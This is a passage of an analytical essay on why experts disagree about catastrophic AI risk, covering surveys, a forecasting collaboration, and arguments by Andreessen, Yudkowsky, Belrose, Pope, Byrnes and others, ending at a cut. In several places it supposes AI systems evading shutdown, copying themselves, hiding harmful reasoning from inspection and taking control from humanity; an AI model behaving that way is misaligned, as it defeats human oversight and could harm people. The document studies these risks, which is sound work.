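Industry respondents in the table were the most likely to think the risks are overstated, but they also disagreed more strongly than any other group, including the safety researchers, that safety work is a waste of time. A one-sided optimist would accept both claims. On average, industry respondents also agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. There were only about 18 of them, so the exact ranking of the groups could easily change in another sample.

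Mixed views were common in the sample as a whole. Forty-three per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120 per cent, so at least 20 per cent of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since someone who puts the risk at 3 per cent may think that people who say 50 per cent are exaggerating and that 3 per cent is still far too high.

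Views on AI welfare had little connection with the other beliefs, but they differed by about a point between safety researchers and the other two groups. A sample of 111 is also too small to establish that two beliefs are unrelated. If the true correlation were 0.2, a survey of this size would detect it only slightly more than half the time.

Field suspects that many sceptics just do not know the safety literature. One of its central ideas is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. Experts who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only -0.23. The difference was bigger for "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew that term well,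 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

Worry may lead people to read about safety as much as reading about it makes them worry. Field also had respondents read one of four short passages. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article on AI. None clearly changed people's beliefs. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments.

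About 90 per cent of the people Field emailed did not reply. People with firm opinions are probably more likely to answer a survey about catastrophe, which would make the clusters look more distinct than they are among all experts.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 11 sceptics, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent, and 11 concerned people, whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject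 well.

The two groups debated for eight weeks in April and May 2023. They used an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

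| Median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of the language model GPT-4.

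The disagreement does not seem to come from misunderstanding. At the end, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and their lists largely matched. Both said the sceptics' best points were that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. They said the concerned group's best points included the difficulty of controlling AI, the speed of progress and the pressure on companies to be careless.

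People can list an opponent's arguments without giving them any weight, so the forecasts are better evidence that participants accepted some inconvenient claims. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, compared with 88 per cent for the median concerned participant. The sceptics therefore accepted one of the main premises of the pessimists' case. They also gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, through extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery, compared with the concerned group's 40 per cent. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

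The remaining disagreements look more one-sided. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four:

- how long it will take AI to far surpass people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

On each question, the sceptics tended to give the reassuring answer and the concerned group the alarming one.

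The way FRI chose the participants could produce this pattern even if none of them were biased. Suppose a large number of people answer four unrelated questions by tossing a coin for each, and researchers recruit only those with at least three hopeful answers or at least three gloomy ones. On every question, 80 per cent of the hopeful recruits will have the hopeful answer, compared with 20 per cent of the gloomy recruits. Selecting people for extreme estimates of the total risk has much the same effect, because few people with a mix of hopeful and gloomy answers reach an extreme total.

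FRI also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Participants considered 33 questions that would be settled by 2030. For each one, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely they would then think a catastrophe was. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A "yes" would raise the sceptics' estimates of the risk, and a "no" would lower the concerned group's. But FRI expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups by only roughly 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

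Some of this stubbornness follows from how probabilities work, and a sceptic who seems immovable may be reasoning consistently. A person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent therefore cannot consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of ever putting it above 1 per cent.

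The same rule means that nobody can treat every possible answer as support for their own view. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts the risk at 25 per cent and names a discovery that would count heavily against her view, lowering her estimate to 6.2 per cent. She thinks the discovery has a 20 per cent chance of happening, so her estimate must rise to 29.7 per cent if it does not happen.

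Conditional forecasts are therefore a promising way to measure belief overkill directly, because it would show up in how likely people think each answer is. A sceptic who expects the reassuring answer to all 33 questions, including unrelated ones, would be much better evidence of belief overkill than a single estimate of doom. A study designed to measure this would need to choose the questions in advance and recruit people with moderate views as well.

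The two groups were also unsure about different things. The concerned group cared most about questions about AI safety research, whereas the sceptics cared more about questions about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Evidence that settled one group's doubts would often not change the other group's views. Participants in both groups thought it would be very informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because trusted peers would change their minds only if something important had happened, though some participants may just follow their friends.

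### Worry about AI and worry about asteroids

The collaboration grew out of the 2022 forecasting tournament mentioned in the last section, which FRI held for experts and superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments.

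FRI's summary of the tournament, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, reports that estimates were highly correlated across topics. Participants who gave higher figures for AI tended to give higher figures for nuclear weapons and biological threats as well. The next table compares specialists in each subject with superforecasters. The pathogen figures come from Clancy (2023), *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, and the nuclear figures come from a reader's comment on FRI's announcement.

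| Cause of human extinction by 2100 | Median specialist | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 6 |

The two groups' estimates differ most on AI in percentage points, but the ratio between them is about as large for nuclear war and far larger for engineered pathogens. So the experts are more pessimistic about these other risks too.

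Some of these risks have a common cause. AI could help someone design a pathogen, for example, so a person who expects rapid progress in AI has a reason to worry about both. But Clancy points to a gap on natural disasters that is much harder to explain this way, since AI does not make an asteroid more likely to hit the Earth. The tournament asked for the chance that, before 2100, a natural disaster such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano eruption would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The third of participants most worried about AI put it at 0.14 per cent, which is 14 times the least worried third's estimate of 0.01 per cent.

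Clancy takes this as a sign of bias and thinks the pessimists are more likely to be the biased group. Gloomy people may be drawn to studying catastrophes, where their predictions can rarely be checked, whereas superforecasters earn the title by making predictions that can be checked soon. This is plausible, but excessive optimism about disasters that happen once in thousands of years would also go uncorrected. Many of the experts may also have learned about several of these risks from the same people, since about 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

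Another possible explanation is that people differ in how they use very small numbers. Someone reluctant to write anything below 0.1 per cent will give high estimates for asteroids and supervolcanoes without being especially pessimistic. When FRI asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 10,000", their estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower than when it asked for percentages. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities. Even a fairly small effect could account for a difference of 0.13 percentage points, but the effect could hardly explain why someone puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 25 per cent.

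Neither explanation involves belief overkill. A high risk from asteroids does not support the conclusion that AI is dangerous, so nobody needs to believe in it to defend that conclusion. If temperament or a habit with numbers can link people's answers about AI and asteroids, it can also link their answers about control, misuse and government failure, and researchers might mistake that link for belief overkill. A good survey would therefore include a few questions like the one about natural disasters, and check how much of the correlation between people's answers to different questions about AI remains after accounting for their answers to these.

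Clancy also notes that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put the chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4 per cent and the worst fifth at 7 per cent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent. He suggests that the people who best understand their opponents' arguments are less worried. But people often assume that others think as they do. The median expert in the tournament put the risk at 6 per cent, so anyone who put it at 32 per cent and assumed that others agreed would predict their forecasts badly, however well she understood their arguments.

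Another reader's comment quotes the tournament report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between the participants most and least concerned about AI on 45 shorter-term indicators. For instance, the experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Both dates were too late, but the two groups differed much less on this question than on the risk of extinction. If the participants had fitted all their beliefs to a conclusion about AI risk, they would probably have disagreed more about how fast AI would improve, since rapid progress is part of the usual case for worry.

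### Experts, voters and the dangers of AI

Members of the public seem more inclined than experts to treat the dangers of AI as a single problem. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared the views of American voters and AI experts on 18 scenarios. Both groups thought that threats to civilisation were less likely than economic or ethical problems but would do more harm. Voters thought these threats were more likely than the experts did.

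Voters' estimates for different scenarios were also more correlated than experts' estimates. Voters who thought misuse of AI likely tended to expect geopolitical trouble, and those who expected geopolitical trouble tended to expect catastrophe. Experts' estimates showed few clear correlations, which suggests that they judged the scenarios more independently. Part of the difference may be statistical, because experts are harder to recruit than voters and correlations are harder to detect in small samples.

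Voters could have good reasons for connecting these risks, since a state that misuses AI may well start a war. A general feeling of dread would also lead them to connect the risks. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites research in which the public was more likely than experts to feel such dread about unfamiliar or abstract technological threats.

Correlations among dangers are a weak test of belief overkill, because greater capability makes many dangers worse at once. Correlations between dangers and benefits would be a better test. If people judge AI by a single good or bad feeling, those who see large risks should see small benefits, as happened with nuclear power. If they judge it by how capable they expect it to become, those who see large risks should also see large benefits. A survey that included both kinds of people could find no correlation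 because their answers cancelled out. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking respondents how capable they expect AI to become and comparing those who give the same answer.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the risks of AI but not its benefits, so the survey captures only part of the experts' views on AI. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated 24 risks, from fraud and loss of privacy to AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. After each round, they could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. Assuming companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Even assuming practical, cost-effective precautions, they gave all 24 at least a 5 per cent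 chance.

No single expert need have believed this apparent one-sided package, because each rated only the risks in their own field. People also often specialise in a danger because they think it is serious. "Catastrophic" covered a wide range of outcomes, including a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which one very destructive hurricane can cause. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of conclusion, because they did not ask about the risks in combination and the outcomes are probably correlated.

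The experts did distinguish between risks when they could compare them all. When asked to pick the three that concerned them most, only 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular answer. Excessive reliance on AI came eighth in this list, though specialists had ranked it twentieth for severity. The experts also thought precautions would reduce the chance of dangerous capabilities causing a catastrophe from 21.5 to 12 per cent, and the chance of competition between developers causing one from 16.6 to 7 per cent. But the questions were all about harm, so an expert who expected AI to save millions of lives could have given the same answers as one who expected it to save none.

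## What published cases for and against AI risk concede

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey could answer only the questions they received. People who write essays about AI choose their own questions, so they can mention facts that count against their conclusions if they want to. Most arguments about AI risk touch on some of the same seven questions:

- how capable AI will become
- how fast it will improve
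- whether people can control it by default
- whether they will notice failures in time
- whether defences can match misuse
- whether institutions will respond well
- how large the benefits will be

On each question, an author may support their conclusion, concede something against it, or stay silent. Silence does not imply denial, because someone explaining why AI is dangerous has no duty to discuss its uses in medicine. Concessions also vary in value, since some do not weaken the author's case.

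### Three texts compared

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen argues that AI will improve almost everything people care about and that companies should build it as fast as they can. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that AGI will kill everyone if the world stays on its present course. MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, later published an edited version with 36 numbered points. The table compares these two pieces with *Are you just pessimistic?*, Yudkowsky and Soares's answer to readers on the If Anyone Builds It website.

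| Question | Andreessen | *AGI Ruin*, MIRI version | If Anyone Builds It, online answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Supports: "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel" | Supports: "will not be upper-bounded by human ability" | Supports: "far smarter than any human" |
| Speed | Supports: "will accelerate very quickly from here" | Supports: "Fast capability gains seem likely" | Silent |
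| Control | Supports: "owned by people and controlled by people" | Supports: "not automatically nice" | Supports: developers have "very little ability" to choose an AI's aims |
| Noticing failures | Silent | Supports: "you can't rely on behavioral inspection" | Silent |
| Defence against misuse | Concedes that AI will help criminals and terrorists, "no question" | Silent | Silent |
| Institutions | Supports: "We don't even need new laws" | Supports: developers show "substantially less real caution" than bridge builders | Concedes that humanity can "hit the brakes" |
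| Benefits | Supports: "the most important – and best – thing our civilization has ever created" | Silent | Silent |

Andreessen and Yudkowsky agree on more than their opposing conclusions suggest. Both expect AI to become extremely capable and to improve quickly, though Andreessen takes this to mean larger benefits and Yudkowsky takes it to mean less time to prepare. Both also think AI is very hard to stop. Andreessen says that anyone can learn to build it from free courses, books and videos, and that preventing this might take a world government monitoring every computer. Yudkowsky says that GPUs, the chips AI runs on, are everywhere and that researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Andreessen concludes that a ban is hopeless, while Yudkowsky concludes that two years after one developer gains the power to destroy the world, five others will have it too.

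So these two authors do not hold opposite packages. Their main factual disagreement is about control.

Three texts are too few to show how often either camp makes concessions. If half of all pessimistic essays contained a concession that weakened their case, two chosen at random would both lack one a quarter of the time. Yudkowsky wrote one of the two pessimistic texts here and co-wrote the other, so they are not independent samples. Famous essays may also be more one-sided than most, because readers remember and share forceful ones.

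### The dangers Andreessen accepts

Andreessen rejects the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, cause mass unemployment or create crippling inequality, but he accepts that it will help people who want to do harm. He adds a danger that he calls the greatest of all, which is that China's government might come to dominate AI and spread its methods of controlling people around the world.

Conceding these two dangers does little to weaken Andreessen's argument, because he thinks the answer to both is more AI. He wants governments and companies to use it to defend against attacks, and he wants the West to outpace China. He could be right about both, but admitting that some attacks may be easier to carry out than to stop would weaken his argument more. He suggests dealing with fake videos by having people sign genuine ones cryptographically, which would be fairly cheap once the system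 existed. But someone who releases an engineered virus has to succeed only once, while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine and get it to billions of people. Andreessen says the abilities that help attackers will also help defenders, but he does not discuss which side they will help more.

This matters because some people think misuse is the main danger. In *ASI existential risk*, a talk on why experts disagree, Nielsen argues that superintelligence would be dangerous mainly because it would give people power and make destructive technologies easier to create. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. Andreessen does not quite make this mistake, but he spends far more effort ridiculing killer robots than showing that defence would win.

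Andreessen also seems to trust governments more in some roles than in others. He expects them to prosecute AI-assisted crimes and help build AI defences. But he also expects large companies to capture any regulator, and says the 2010 law meant to deal with "too big to fail" banks left them much larger. Both views may be correct, since police forces and regulators do different jobs. He would still have to explain why companies that could capture a regulator could not also capture a large government defence programme. The critic Alan Jacobs, in notes on his copy of the essay, asks who is supposed to build these defences if the government must stay out of the way.

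Andreessen turns even his concession about inequality into an argument for AI. He agrees that inequality is a problem but blames it on housing, education and health care, the sectors where he thinks governments do most to keep new technology out.

On control, Andreessen argues that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. This argument is weak, because a chess program is not alive either, yet it reliably steers games towards checkmate. A much more capable system could steer events towards an outcome that nobody wanted. Jacobs notices that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when he lists its benefits and as mere code when he discusses its dangers. The complaint is partly unfair, because a program can give patient and kind answers without feeling anything. But Andreessen does count AI's abilities fully when he estimates its benefits,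 and largely ignores them when he considers whether people could lose control of it.

### Yudkowsky's list

None of the 36 points in MIRI's version of *AGI Ruin* is a reason for hope, partly because Yudkowsky wrote the list to answer people who had many different ideas about how humanity could survive AGI. He introduced the original as "a poorly organized list of individual rants". A list of replies to hopeful arguments will contain only bad news, much as Diamond's list of reasons for the early start of farming contained only advantages.

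He concedes before the list begins that the problem is not impossible. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months, because the methods that work would turn out to be simple. He is pessimistic because researchers do not have a century and cannot learn from a mistake that kills everyone.

Many of the 36 points stem from this second reason. If the first serious failure is fatal, developers cannot safely test an AI in dangerous conditions, so they have to train it in safe ones and hope that its good behaviour carries over. Any problem that appears only in very capable systems will appear too late. Someone who accepts the premise can reasonably accept all of this.

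The premise does less to explain Yudkowsky's low opinion of the people involved. He says that companies trying to build AGI look for flaws less diligently than engineers checking an ordinary bridge, and that most AI safety researchers pick problems on which they can appear to succeed. He connects this behavior to the premise by saying that the worst problems do not affect today's products, so companies have little immediate reason to work on them. The connection is plausible but fairly loose, since people sometimes prepare for disasters that have not happened yet.

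Several of Yudkowsky's points are fallbacks in case an earlier one fails. He says nobody knows what is going on inside a large model. He adds that even if a careful company discovered that its model was planning to kill people and refused to run it, a less careful company would destroy the world two years later. He also warns that training a model to avoid detectably bad thoughts would partly improve its thoughts and partly teach it to hide the bad ones. A reader could easily conclude that no discovery would be good news.

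Fallbacks like these make sense if survival requires several things to go right, as Soares argued in a 2022 essay that put the risk above 90 per cent. Suppose it requires five independent things, each with a 50 per cent chance. The risk of catastrophe is then about 97 per cent, and guaranteeing one of them lowers it only to about 94 per cent. A pessimist with these estimates can consistently treat a breakthrough as minor, but should still acknowledge that the risk has fallen, because four such breakthroughs would bring it down to 50 per cent.

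Yudkowsky has become more hopeful about stopping AI, or at least writes about it more hopefully. In *AGI Ruin* he says that restraint by the most powerful groups would only delay disaster unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. On the If Anyone Builds It website, he and Soares say that humanity can stop and that doing so could be enough to put it on a good course. These statements are compatible, since a strict international ban might stop both kinds of progress. But the later one also suits authors who want governments to act, because few people join a campaign they think is hopeless.

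*The Problem*, MIRI's statement of the pessimists' case, also includes evidence that could justify more hope. It mentions a bipartisan US Senate forum on AI "doomsday scenarios" and a warning from the Secretary-General of the United Nations. MIRI cites these as signs of how widely people share its concern. They are also signs that governments are paying attention, which led some of the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate to lower their estimates of the risk.

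Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about stopping is a concession about their forecast, because catastrophe is less likely if stopping is possible. But it helps the case for a ban, since a ban is worth attempting only if it could work.

They also say they are more optimistic than most people about nuclear power, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and less worried about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. This is some evidence that they are not gloomy about everything, unlike the forecasters who worried about both AI and asteroids. It does not show that they are even-handed about AI, because nuclear power has no bearing on whether AI is safe. More relevantly, they say in a footnote that even a fifty-fifty chance of extinction would be more than enough to justify an aggressive international response. If so, they could accept several of the optimists' arguments and still want the same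 policy.

### A dispute over whether AI is easy to control

AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They call this "a tail risk worth considering". This is a larger concession than it sounds, because a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths.

Belrose and Pope base part of their case on a comparison with bringing up children. They argue that parents cannot see or edit what goes on in a child's brain, yet most children still grow up to be reasonably kind, so developers, who can see and edit everything inside an AI, should do better. They admit that upbringing is "highly imperfect" and that many people are selfish when they can get away with it. But they blame this on the crudeness of parents' tools, and so count it as another reason to expect AI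 to be easier to control than people are. They are treating kind adults as evidence that even crude methods work, and selfish adults as evidence that better methods would help. Both claims may be true, but almost any mixture of kind and selfish adults could be used to support an argument of this form.

Pope gives another reason for optimism in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. He argues that AI systems will occupy only a small part of the range of possible minds, fairly close to our own, because they learn mostly from human writing. Yudkowsky's list describes AI as "utterly alien". Neither author concedes much on this question, though a system could resemble people in some respects and be very strange in others.

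The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied to Belrose and Pope in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He is much more pessimistic than they are, but he does not treat every objection to their essay as evidence of doom. For example, he thinks children turn out kind mainly because evolution gave them the right drives, not because parents shaped them, though he says this is not an argument for doom. He agrees that developers can inspect every number inside a language model, and asks optimists to agree that it might take decades to find an intuitive explanation for why the model wrote "apple" instead of "banana". He thinks neither fact should be enough to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

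Byrnes also says that he would find many of the optimists' and pessimists' arguments plausible if developers kept training AI much as they trained the language models of the time, and he does not know which he would believe. He is pessimistic partly because he expects future AI to work differently, more like a human brain that keeps learning as it thinks.

Byrnes's other reason applies even if the control problem has an easy solution, because he thinks some people would not use it. To win a war or get rich, because they thought it wrong to make AIs subservient, or just to see what happened, they might build an AI with strong aims of its own. Humanity's survival would then depend on regulation and on whether attack or defence had the advantage, among other things. He says that reasonable people can disagree about this, but not that they can reasonably put the chance of a catastrophic takeover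 as low as 1 per cent.

He asks Belrose and Pope to say clearly that their essay will not apply if developers train the most powerful AI in a very different way. Belrose has replied that their arguments would hold for a wide range of systems, as long as developers could adjust the systems' internals directly. That reply is more useful than a general admission of uncertainty because it gives a condition under which the argument would fail.

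*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, another critical reply, gives the optimists less credit. Its author suspects that anyone who came to understand how a model works would also see ways to make it more capable, so safety research could speed up AI development. This is a real drawback of work that most people consider purely good. The author also compares well-behaved models to squirrels, which evolution has trained to reproduce. Squirrels haven't invented birth control, but nobody expects them to, so this reveals little about what a cleverer animal would do. The comparison is a fair reason to treat the good behaviour of today's models as only weak evidence of how more capable ones would behave.

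### Authors who grant more to the other side

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* in 2022 by listing where he agreed and disagreed. He agreed that powerful AI systems had a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, and that people might not agree about the danger until it had become serious. He disagreed about how much researchers could learn beforehand. He accused Yudkowsky of treating the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try as if it meant that earlier experiments can teach them nothing. In MIRI's version of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky does say that researchers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, but he makes little use of the point.

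In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal technology" that will change society over decades, as electricity did. That year, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and, in one of its two endings, kills everyone. Members of the two groups later wrote a joint statement of what they agreed on. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI alignment is unsolved, and that a very powerful AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Kokotajlo's group accepted that such an AGI might not arrive this decade, and that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

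Each group conceded a point that helps the other. They could do so without changing their forecasts, because much of their disagreement was about when very powerful AI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be.

An author can also be even-handed about the dangers themselves. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, points out that different risks call for opposite policies. Some risks are reasons to restrict access to the most powerful models, limit open-source releases and keep research secret. The risk that a small group will use AI to seize power is a reason to spread AI widely and make its use by governments and companies more transparent. The author doubts that either extreme would turn out well. Someone who worries about all these risks will therefore find drawbacks in almost any policy, even before considering AI's benefits.

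Some sceptics think others exaggerate the dangers of AI but still want protections that nobody would need if it carried no serious risk. The guide *Against doom and pause AI* argues that campaigning about doom may get in the way of better measures, including safety evaluations, standards for releasing models and research into how models work.

### What advocates leave out

Christiano was writing largely for people who worked on the same problem, and the joint statement existed to record agreement. Andreessen, by contrast, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* that he wrote his essay because of a "hysterical freakout" in Washington, as Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. The page for *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), a podcast he recorded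 with a partner at his investment firm, says that the essay "aimed to dispel fears". In Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope says that he and others who do not expect doom are also trying to advance their view in the public conversation.

These writers may all privately accept more than they write. Like the supporters of the test ban, people trying to influence AI policy have a political reason to keep quiet about the drawbacks of their positions, so an omission from a campaigning essay is weak evidence of belief overkill.

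An outright denial is stronger evidence of what an advocate believes than an omission, because he can leave out a danger that he privately takes seriously. Andreessen says that four of the five dangers are "not actually real", and he must believe this unless he is willing to mislead his readers.

Andreessen also attributes other people's disagreement with him to advocacy. He divides supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely fear disaster, and "Bootleggers", who would profit from the rules. The names come from the American ban on alcohol, which devout Christians supported on moral grounds and which made illegal sellers rich. He puts many AI safety researchers among the Bootleggers because they earn their living from the subject. Jacobs replies that Andreessen will become much richer if AI succeeds. Both sides have financial reasons to exaggerate, but people may also choose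 a job or an investment because of what they already believe.

Researchers who acknowledge AI's benefits can still be accused of attacking it. Andreessen suggests that universities pay some people to attack AI and links to a Stanford project as an example. Jacobs followed the link and found that the researchers had reported many benefits along with some causes for concern.

Concessions do not necessarily make an argument more persuasive either. Near the end of the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues played American soldiers a radio talk arguing that the war with Japan would be long. Some soldiers heard only the arguments for this, and others also heard the case for a quick victory. The two versions were about equally persuasive overall, but the one-sided talk worked better on soldiers who already expected a long war, and the two-sided talk worked better on those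 who did not.

In a 1999 review of many such experiments, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that people who raised objections and refuted them were slightly more persuasive than people who ignored them. Outside advertising, people who raised objections without refuting them were slightly less persuasive than people who ignored them.

Andreessen and Yudkowsky both write in the way this research favours, spending much of their space on other people's arguments and nearly always rejecting them. An advocate has reason to do this even if he privately thinks some of the objections are good. The number of objections an author mentions therefore doesn't show how balanced his essay is. Readers can judge that better by looking for objections he doesn't reject.

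### How advocates may persuade themselves

An advocate who knows the other side's best points at first may lose sight of them while preparing a case. In a 2009 review, William Hart and colleagues found that people choose material that agrees with them almost twice as often as material that does not (odds ratio 1.92). Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found in 2006 that the people with the strongest political beliefs and the most knowledge spent 25 to 50 per cent longer on arguments they disagreed with, and used most of the extra time to think of reasons to reject those arguments.

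Biases at different stages can multiply. Suppose there are equally good arguments on both sides of a question, but someone reads 1.92 that she likes for every one she dislikes, gives the ones she likes 10 per cent more weight, and is 10 per cent more likely to remember them. Her side will then seem about 2.3 times as strong as the other. The calculation is only illustrative, and most of the research behind it concerns politics, not AI. But people who forecast the effects of advanced AI rarely find out quickly that they were wrong, so they have few chances to correct such a bias. It could affect either camp, since some people want to look forward to a bright future and others take pride in facing a grim one.

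Some of this behaviour is reasonable. Someone who has examined many bad arguments for a view has reason to expect the next one to be bad. Andrew Little proved in 2025 that researchers cannot tell motivated reasoning from unbiased reasoning that started from different beliefs if they know only which side a person favours and not what she believed beforehand. Readers of a published essay usually have the same difficulty.

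Experiments can separate the effects of people's beliefs from those of their preferences. In 2024 Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto measured both and asked people to rate the methods of scientific studies. People rated a study's methods lower when its results clashed with their politics than when they had not seen the results, and their preferences had an effect beyond that of their beliefs. Researchers could do the same with AI optimists and pessimists by asking them to judge the methods of a safety test either before or after learning whether the model had passed.

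## The dispute over pausing AI, consideration by consideration

A pause usually means that developers stop training the most capable AI systems for a time, while people keep using existing systems. Seven considerations come up repeatedly, some favoring a pause and some opposing it: the danger of continuing, the progress of safety research during a pause, a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends, rivals who carry on, the difficulty of enforcement, the benefits people would forgo, and the concentration of power.

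### From an open letter to a bill in Congress

In March 2023, 30,000 people signed an open letter asking companies to pause training AI systems, according to *AI Pause Debate Week*, which introduced the Effective Altruism Forum's debate that September. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that everyone in the debate thought AI was dangerous, but that the organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month pause the letter had requested. Some participants wanted to pause just before AI became dangerous, for no longer than the leading developers' head start over their rivals. Others wanted a pause until governments had set up a regulator, a pause for as long as possible, or no pause at all.

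Most participants published an essay and ignored the others. The policy researcher David Manheim, who wanted international regulation, was an exception and later listed what the debate had taught him. He now thought that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued, that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, and that governments might well adopt a crude pause of fixed length, which he thought would be bad. Some of these changes helped his case and others hurt it, so someone prone to belief overkill would find such a list hard to write.

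In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. The ban would last until the public strongly supported building superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. The institute's co-founder Max Tegmark defended this ban against Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

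Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a stricter law, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the ban would be permanent and that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. One supporter, the OpenAI researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", conceding that a permanent ban might deprive humanity of great benefits.

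The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Reason magazine objected in November 2026 that this would criminalise AI that already exists. A person could accept the objection and still want to ban more powerful systems.

Eleven days before the bill appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They did not propose to stop, and Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress "will still seem fast".

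### The danger of continuing

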